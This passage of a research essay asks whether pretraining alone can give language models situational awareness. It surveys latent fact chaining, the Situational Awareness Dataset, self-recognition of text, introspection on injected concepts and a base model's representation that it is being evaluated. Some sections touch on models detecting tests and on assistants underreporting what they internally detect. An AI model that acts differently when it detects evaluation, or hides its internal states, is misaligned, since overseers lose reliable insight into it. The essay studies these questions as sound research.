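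The researchers could not firmly explain why the network succeeded with a fact from pretraining. One idea is that a network can use a middle link, such as Scala, to connect two facts only if that link appears in many other facts. This would favour self-location, because "language model" and "training data" appear in a great many facts. The network would also learn every link from the same varied corpus in pretraining, so the failure with two invented facts may be weak evidence about what happens there. Papers about datasets often print sample documents next to the description of how the makers filtered them, so two of the links would appear in one document.

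Other work suggests that even large models chain facts only part of the time. Balesni and colleagues cite research in which networks worked out the intermediate fact but later layers often didn't use it, and an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both two-step reasoning and shortcuts. To explain their own result, Imran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have gone from the German replies to a description and then to the name, or that the name and the description may lie so close together in its internal representations that German activates both. Only a model that reasons in steps should be able to say which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. In pretraining, association alone could make a network represent "language model" more strongly as it reads certain text, without the network using that connection to predict anything.

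### How many facts current models can chain

Researchers who use real facts have to rule out shortcuts. A model might correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born simply because it associates her with the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. According to Balesni and colleagues, this research showed that memorised answers could explain most, but not all, of the earlier successes.

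In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) wrote new questions from facts that models already know, designed to make shortcuts difficult. ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning, which the models could not use in this test.) One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

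| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored at or near chance. For the Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro figures, Greenblatt followed each question with the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the model more computation before it had to answer. Without these added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's interface offered no way to switch off written reasoning, so he used a workaround and couldn't entirely rule out hidden reasoning. The scores without the added numbers are the better guide to pretraining, because ordinary text doesn't provide that extra computation before an answer.

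OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on a lookup task with chains of up to ten links, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). The post doesn't specify whether the links came from the prompt or from training, which is an important difference. When Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt as tables and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three links perfectly and chains of four links more than 75% of the time. The Astra post also estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can do half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with an earlier estimate of three minutes for GPT-5.5.

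Informal tests with recalled facts suggest the same. On 24 newly written questions, Astra often linked four or five facts, while GPT-5.6 Sol linked two or three. Astra always answered one question when it named a city at the start, but only 20% of the time when the question identified that city through three further clues. One possible reason for the improvement is that Astra's network runs text through some of its layers more than once. This would give it several chances to look up a fact and might remove the problem of facts stored in the wrong order.

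These are all assistant models, so post-training may have contributed to the ability. But the facts they combine come mostly from pretraining, and people rarely write down such odd combinations. Models have evidently learned to combine facts in ways that did not appear in any training document.

### Four steps towards self-location

These results allow a step-by-step account of how a network could reach self-knowledge. It would first learn how developers train models, then learn what training inputs look like, then detect that its current input fits that description, and finally use this to make a prediction.

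| Step | Lowers the loss alone? | Closest evidence | Training in that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how developers train models | Yes, on text about AI | Models answer technical questions about AI | Pretraining, tested mostly after post-training |
| Learn what training inputs look like | Yes, as facts in papers and as habits on all text | Networks infer a page's source and adapt to their context length | Pretraining |
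| Notice that the present input fits | No known saving | GPT-4o infers that it is Pangolin from German replies | Fine-tuning of an assistant |
| Predict something from the fit | Yes, if habits have left anything to save | Models act on descriptions and chain facts, but not facts about their own corpus | Fine-tuning, or recall of facts from pretraining |

The table combines two ways of learning what training inputs look like. A network learns statements about inputs from research papers, such as the statement that a tokenizer cuts text into pieces. It also learns habits from the inputs themselves, such as the attention patterns that Barbero and colleagues traced to context length. Both lower the loss, but the network need not connect them. It can predict the word "tokenizer" in a paper and predict its own next token correctly without representing that the paper explains the habit.

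The network would make that connection if it noticed that its text looks like a language model's training corpus. Berglund and colleagues point out that most of a model's documents come from American websites of the 2020s, a tiny part of all the times and places where people have used language. Being a language model's training corpus would explain that skew well. However, the network can learn directly how common such websites are, and the explanation is another constant, so on its own it doesn't help predict any particular token.

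Combining separately learned facts lowers a network's prediction loss only when it lets the network predict something that the patterns it has already learned would miss. Berglund and colleagues give an artificial example. Suppose that many texts in a corpus end with a hash, a string of characters that a fixed program computes from the text, and that another document contains the program's code. The network couldn't learn the rule from any number of examples, so it could predict the hashes only by applying the code. This would take a great deal of computation for any practical hash function. It wouldn't require self-knowledge, because a human predicting the same text could also apply the code.

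### Whether a general ability could fill the gap

The missing signal is at the point where the network notices the fit, and a small model shows when one would appear. Let n be how strongly the network links its input to a description of training data, u how well it turns such links into predictions, and b the largest possible saving:

$$L(n,u) = L_0 - b\,n\,u$$

The derivative with respect to n is −bu. If the network can't use a link between the input and the description, u is zero and training doesn't strengthen that link. Wheaton's argument about deception had the same form, but pretraining penalized one of its two factors, long-term goals. Here, the ability to combine facts is useful for many other reasons, so u can grow while n is still zero. The derivative is then no longer zero, and even a weak link lowers the loss a little.

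Ordinary text gives a network practice in this kind of reasoning. Wikipedia publishes a style guide, courts publish rules for filings, and textbooks explain how a sonnet rhymes. A network that recognises a sonnet and predicts its last word from the rhyme scheme is applying a learned description to the current text. It could use a published account of how a corpus was filtered in the same way, as a kind of style guide for the whole corpus.

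Partial ability would bring only a small part of the saving, though. Suppose that a fact about the corpus determines which of 50 equally likely words comes next. A network that can't use the fact has a loss of 3.91 nats. If it identifies the right word 20% of the time, about the rate that Llama 3 8B Instruct reached with one invented fact, the best it can do is give its guess a probability of 20% and divide the rest among the other 49 words:

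$$-0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{49} \approx 3.61 \text{ nats}$$

This saves 0.30 nats, or 8% of what perfect use of the fact would save. If the same proportion applied to the assumed average saving of 0.0002 nats per token from earlier sections, the network would save only 0.000015 nats per token, about as much as it would gain from training on 0.8 billion extra tokens in a run of 1.4 trillion. The signal would therefore be very weak until the network became good at combining facts, which is another reason to expect any benefit to appear late in training or in larger models.

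The tests of chaining are also easier than the real case in one respect. A question about Tesla's age names Tesla and spells out each link. Without such cues in a page of a pretraining corpus, the network would have to recall, unprompted, a description that applies from among descriptions of many corpora. The experiment by Imran and colleagues comes closest to this, and only one model succeeded in it, on one of three characters.

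Even complete success would only connect the page with its corpus, which an outsider could also do. The formula therefore gives a possible signal for making that connection, but none for the model's further conclusion that it is the network being trained on that corpus.

That thought would have to come from generalisation. Berglund and colleagues compare this to scientists accepting that a theory holds for parts of the universe they can never observe, because limiting it to what they can observe would make it more complicated. The models that described themselves as risky provide some support for this, since they were never fine-tuned to describe themselves. But to answer a question about itself, a model must already connect the word "I" with its own behaviour. Post-training teaches assistants to use "I" for the model, whereas in a pretraining corpus the word almost always refers to someone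 else.

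## What models show before and after post-training

If pretraining teaches a network what it is, a base model should show some sign of this before post-training teaches it to use "I" for itself. When researchers compared assistants with the base models they were made from on several kinds of self-knowledge, the assistants nearly always did better. But a base model's failure can be hard to interpret, because it is trained to continue text, not to answer questions truthfully.

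### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure what models know about themselves and whether they can act on it. Owain Evans, who worked on it, described the project in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, an interview from August 2024. The researchers had put about 12,000 questions in 17 tasks to 19 models. The tasks include:

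- *Facts about itself.* The model gives its architecture or release date.
- *Influence.* It says what a language model can and can't directly affect.
- *Authorship.* It tells its own text from a person's.
- *Stages of development.* It decides whether a prompt comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or a test of its abilities.
- *Acting on its identity.* The prompt contains one instruction for humans and another for AIs, such as to answer in German, and the model has to follow the right one.
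- *Resisting imitation.* The model repeats "0 1" fifty times and then has to write something that would be very unlikely to come next in pretraining data.

Base models generally did much worse than post-trained models. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5, scored 54, and the researchers put the realistic maximum at about 90. The top score had been rising by roughly ten points a year. All these models are far behind current ones.

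The task about stages comes closest to testing whether a model knows that it is in training. But a raw web page looks like pretraining text and a multiple-choice question looks like a test, so a person who had read about language models could often answer correctly too. A base model could fail the imitation task even if it knew exactly what it was, because pretraining rewards a network for continuing a pattern that has already repeated fifty times.

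Scores rose when the prompt gave the model basic facts about itself. This fits the idea that models know about AI in general but don't reliably connect that knowledge to themselves, since the prompt supplies the connection. However, the same facts directly answer some of the questions.

Lindsey also says that several models tested on the dataset, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two rules applied equally well to a situation, every model was only slightly better than chance at predicting which one it would follow.

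### Why a base model might write about AI

The researchers also tested the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had shared with some research groups. It scored better than chance on quite a few tasks, which surprised Evans. He was most surprised by its answers to a prompt that asked for a detailed description of itself and its situation but didn't mention AI. He had expected it to answer as a person, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did, such as Bob, a programmer in Chicago. AI came up in 15 of GPT-4-base's 20 answers. Some explicitly identified the writer as an AI or a neural network. Others seemed to come from a human who talked a lot about AI, or turned into computer code. The answers were often incoherent.

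Evans doubted that the model had any deep or systematic awareness of its situation. He thought it more likely that the questions resembled ones people ask AI systems, so the model predicted the kind of answer an AI would give. Some of the prompts asked how the writer had come to be in its situation and whether there had been different stages, which would be odd questions to ask a person. Evans still found the result impressive because he assumed the training data, which ended in 2021, contained very few conversations between people and AIs.

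15 in 20 is much higher than the 0.8% that Šekrst found when she asked OLMo 2 1B plain questions about inner life. But GPT-4-base is a far larger model, and Evans counted any answer that discussed AI, while Šekrst counted only answers in which the model spoke as an AI. Answers that only mentioned AIs were common in her experiment too.

A base model's own mistakes could also lead it to write as an AI. Suppose it is continuing a mathematics tutorial and writes that 8,051 = 79 × 103. The true factors, 83 and 97, are hard to find without written working, but the mistake is easy to spot, because 9 × 3 ends in 7, not 1. When the network reads its own line back, it has evidence that the author is careless in a way that language models often are and tutors rarely are. If the odds that a machine wrote the page start at 1 to 1,000, and each such mistake is 20 times as likely on a machine-written page,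 three mistakes raise them to

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 20^3 = 8 \text{ to } 1$$

The network would then continue the page with the text it predicts for a machine-written page. In some well-known examples of AI writing, the AI seems to reflect on what it is.

In this case the network would correctly identify the text as written by a language model, but in the same way as it identifies any other author. Another model's mistakes would lead to the same result. Pretraining may well reward a network for recognising machine-written pages, but it can't have rewarded the network for recognising its *own* mistakes, because they never appear in the corpus.

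### Confidence on self-generated text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a sign of self-recognition that doesn't depend on asking the model anything. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other assistants answer the same 20 questions, and then measured Llama's output entropy as it read each set of answers. Output entropy is the model's own uncertainty about the next token:

$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

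where q_i is the probability the model gives to token i. Llama was less uncertain when it read its own answers than when it read any other model's. When the researchers tested all five assistants on one another's answers, each was least uncertain on its own, so Llama's answers were not simply easier to predict. The gap was close to zero for models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

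The base version of Llama read the same answers and showed no such gap. However, the assistant had written those answers, so the base model was not tested on its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey avoided this problem in a second experiment, using copies of OLMo-3 32B that its developers had released from several stages of training. They tested each copy on text it had generated itself, and the base model had essentially no gap.

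The gap appeared with supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. In other formats, the fine-tuned model was more uncertain about its own text than about other models' text. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After DPO, the gap appeared in every format, and reinforcement learning widened it further.

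Supervised fine-tuning resembles pretraining in that the model learns to predict fixed text that it did not write. Next-token prediction can therefore produce the gap if the examples are of the right kind. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the assistant's replies makes the model more confident in that role, and that a mechanism already present in base models then amplifies the effect. To study this mechanism, they added a single token to a text and measured how the entropy changed:

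$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

Here H is the entropy before the new token, S is how surprising that token was, and ΔH is the change in entropy afterwards. The constant a was similar in the base model and the assistant, so in both, entropy fell after a token less surprising than expected. The constant β was near zero for the base model, and for the assistant when it read web pages. It was strongly negative at the start of the assistant's own reply, so entropy fell there even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

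Pretraining would reward the response to surprise, because text that has been easy to predict so far will probably stay that way. The response doesn't require identifying who wrote the text. It also shows that a base model tracks how well it is predicting, which it would need to do to detect its own mistakes.

Entropy is not the same as prediction loss. The loss also depends on how often each token really comes next. If p_i is the true probability of token i, then

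$$\text{average loss} = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

Suppose that one of two words comes next, with true probabilities of 60% and 40%. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an entropy and an average loss of 0.67 nats each. If it became more confident and predicted 90% and 10%, its entropy would fall to 0.33 nats, but its loss would rise to 0.98. Lower entropy on a certain kind of text therefore doesn't show that a model predicts it better.

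When a model samples text directly from its own probabilities, p equals q, and no other predictor could have a lower average loss on that text. Base models may therefore have an advantage in predicting their own text even though they show no gap. The gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats in assistants measures confidence rather than loss on a fixed corpus, so it can't be used as the saving per token in the earlier estimate for model-written text.

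The gap in assistants also seems to depend on a particular character. Asvin G. and Lindsey had one model write and read text in eight roles. Entropy was lower when the writing and reading roles matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) asked models in various roles which texts they would claim as their own, and concluded that self-recognition is really recognition of the assistant character. If so, self-recognition depends on a character created mainly by post-training, and it is not surprising that a base model doesn't show it.

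### Recognising one's own writing when asked

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) showed texts to the assistant and base versions of a model with eight billion parameters and asked each version whether it was the author. They recorded how much probability it gave to "Yes". A version scored a point when this probability was higher for its own text than for a matching text by a person, so guessing would give 50%.

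| Texts | Assistant | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations from the Situational Awareness Dataset | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The assistant did better than chance on every set except the Wikipedia answers, where the difference was not statistically significant. It may have recognised the style of AI assistants in general rather than its own. After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, it could mostly no longer tell its own text from another assistant's when choosing between the two.

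Before this, the base model scored worse on the news summaries. Its own summaries were longer than the human ones, but it used greater length as evidence that someone else was the author. It could distinguish the two sets of texts but not identify which set was its own, which is a simple example of the gap between general knowledge and self-locating knowledge.

The assistant also failed to use information that it had. Its own texts were much less surprising to it than human ones, but its answers barely correlated with how surprising a text was. In most cases, it would have scored higher by judging on surprise alone. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar result in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wrote the first few words of its answer, then asked it whether someone had done so. It could often tell by comparing the answer with the one it had been about to give, but it didn't use its internal signals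 related to surprise and entropy.

Newer assistants don't reliably recognise their own writing either. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Each model then tried to pick every text's author from a list of all ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as chance. For the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of them. Only four of the ten ever named themselves.

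When asked only whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. Bai and colleagues suggest that models associate good writing with the best-known companies. In one case GPT-5 relied on outdated general knowledge and ruled itself out on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5 yet.

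### Noticing a change in its own activity

When Lindsey injected concepts into models' internal activity, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named them in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection when there was none. The base models he tested often reported injections that hadn't happened, and none did better than chance overall. He concludes that post-training is key to bringing out the ability, but adds that differences among the post-trained models could also come from pretraining.

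*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base model Gemma3-27B produced claims of detecting an injected concept in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one. The paper also reports that the two abilities appeared at different points in the training of OLMo-3.1-32B, a close relative of the model in the entropy experiment.

| Stage | Lower entropy on its own text (OLMo-3 32B) | Detection rate minus false alarms (OLMo-3.1-32B) |
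|---|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially none | No better than chance |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Only in the assistant's turn | −11.5 points |
| DPO | In all formats | +9.8 points |

The model seems to learn to detect injections by comparing better answers with worse ones. When the researchers fine-tuned it on the better answers alone, it still couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one. When they applied DPO directly to the base model, its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 8.4 points. Preference data on any single subject was enough to produce some ability to detect injections.

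The researchers found components in Gemma3-27B that make the model answer "no" by default, and earlier components that respond to the disturbance by switching this default off. The base model had no such circuit. Post-training therefore appears to build at least part of the mechanism, rather than only teaching the model to report what it could already detect.

Even if a base model could detect injected concepts, that would be little evidence that it knows what it is. An animal might notice that something had disturbed its thoughts without knowing what species it is. Detecting injected concepts would also not lower the loss on the corpus, because nobody injects them during ordinary pretraining.

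### Knowing whether it can recall a fact

Next-token prediction clearly rewards a network for one kind of self-knowledge, which is knowing how well it remembers a fact. When the network reads "The director of the film is", it may remember the name well, vaguely or not at all. Its loss will be lower if it is confident only when its memory is good.

Suppose a model's best guess is right 95% of the time for facts it remembers well and 5% of the time for the rest, and that each kind makes up half of the cases. If the model can't tell them apart, it should give every guess a probability of 50%, and uncertainty over whether the guess is right adds 0.69 nats to its average loss. If it can tell them apart, this falls to 0.20 nats. The model could get this reduction of 0.49 nats in many of the places where the corpus states a fact that a reader can't work out from the context.

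Ricón's argument about constants doesn't apply here, because the network remembers some facts better than others. An outsider couldn't supply the information either without knowing what this network remembers.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, 2025) tested whether pretrained models represent whether they will recall a fact. They collected facts about films, songs, cities and football players, and labelled each one as known or forgotten according to the probability the model gave to the right answer. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activity just before the answer. For Gemma 2 2B, the classifier was right for 82% of new facts, compared with 51% for guessing. Recognising a familiar name would not have been enough, because the model remembered some facts but not others about roughly half of the people,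 places and works in the dataset.

In the Pythia family, the classifier did no better than guessing on the 70-million-parameter model, but beat it by 3 points on the 1.4-billion-parameter model and by 12 points on the 12-billion-parameter model. Tamoyan and colleagues also tested copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter model saved every 5,000 steps during pretraining. The classifier found no signal in the untrained network. The signal appeared early in training and soon levelled off, as one would expect of something that so often helps with prediction.

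The study's title is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. The labels come from the model's own probabilities, and the classifier's input is the activity that produces those probabilities, so the labels and the activity were almost certain to be related. The researchers also say they don't know how next-token prediction leads a network to encode the signal, or which parts of the network use it.

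A network can distinguish strong memories from weak ones without representing that it is a language model or that it is in training. Post-training can still build on this distinction. Ferrando and colleagues, cited by Tamoyan and colleagues, found that pretrained models distinguish familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones, and that assistants reuse the same internal signal to decline questions about the unfamiliar ones.

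### Knowledge that questions don't bring out

A base model might know more about itself than its answers show. On most web pages where someone asks "Who are you?", a person answers. A base model that knew it was a neural network would still predict a person's answer, because that lowers its loss. All four views therefore allow a base model to describe itself as human, so this answer is weak evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge.

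Even after post-training, an assistant may not describe itself as an AI in every context. In *Who Put the I in AI*, the finished OLMo 2 assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when asked directly, often introducing itself as an AI language model. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25. It also lost most of its trained self-description when the prompt lacked the special markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Since a change of format can hide self-descriptions that a model has learned, a base model's failure to describe itself as a model doesn't show that it lacks that knowledge.

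In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and assistants made from them, could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not separate them well, and the models often rated the AI texts as *less* likely to come from an AI than the human ones. Post-training made the answers worse on average.

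On another task, post-training had the opposite effect. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Classifiers could tell almost perfectly from every model's internal activity whether a statement was true, yet several base models answered badly before post-training and well after it. So a base model can represent a fact clearly and still give the wrong answer when asked about it, which could partly explain base models' poor scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset.

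Looking inside a model creates the opposite risk, because a classifier may find information unrelated to self-knowledge. In Laubrock's experiment, a program that only counted words and pairs of words also separated human from AI texts well, so the models may have represented differences in style without representing that one style was their own. Laubrock also cites Heidari and colleagues, who traced how one model represented that it was being evaluated. The representation was already present in the base model and grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning. This is among the best signs that pretraining supplies part of situational awareness, but a network could represent that a text looks like a test without representing that the network itself is being tested.

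There is also evidence that assistants underreport what they detect about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the internal direction that makes Gemma3-27B refuse requests raised its detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that signs of an injected concept appear in a model's middle layers and then fade sharply in the last ones. The paper suggests that post-training may have taught the model to deny such abilities, or that pretraining could be responsible, because claims to have noticed an injected thought hardly ever appear in ordinary text and are therefore unlikely continuations. It did not test either explanation.

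Evans proposed testing how much a base model already knows by fine-tuning it very slightly for situational awareness and measuring how much its scores improve. One could train it on some of the dataset's tasks and test it on the others. A large improvement from a few examples would suggest that the model already had most of the knowledge.

Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing. The resulting model was better than one trained on the same conversations alone at telling human from AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, however, it mistook human writing for AI writing and vice versa. A little training can make a model use a distinction it already represents, but it can also make the model label the two sides the wrong way round.

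None of these problems affects a comparison of prediction losses, because researchers can measure loss without asking a model anything.
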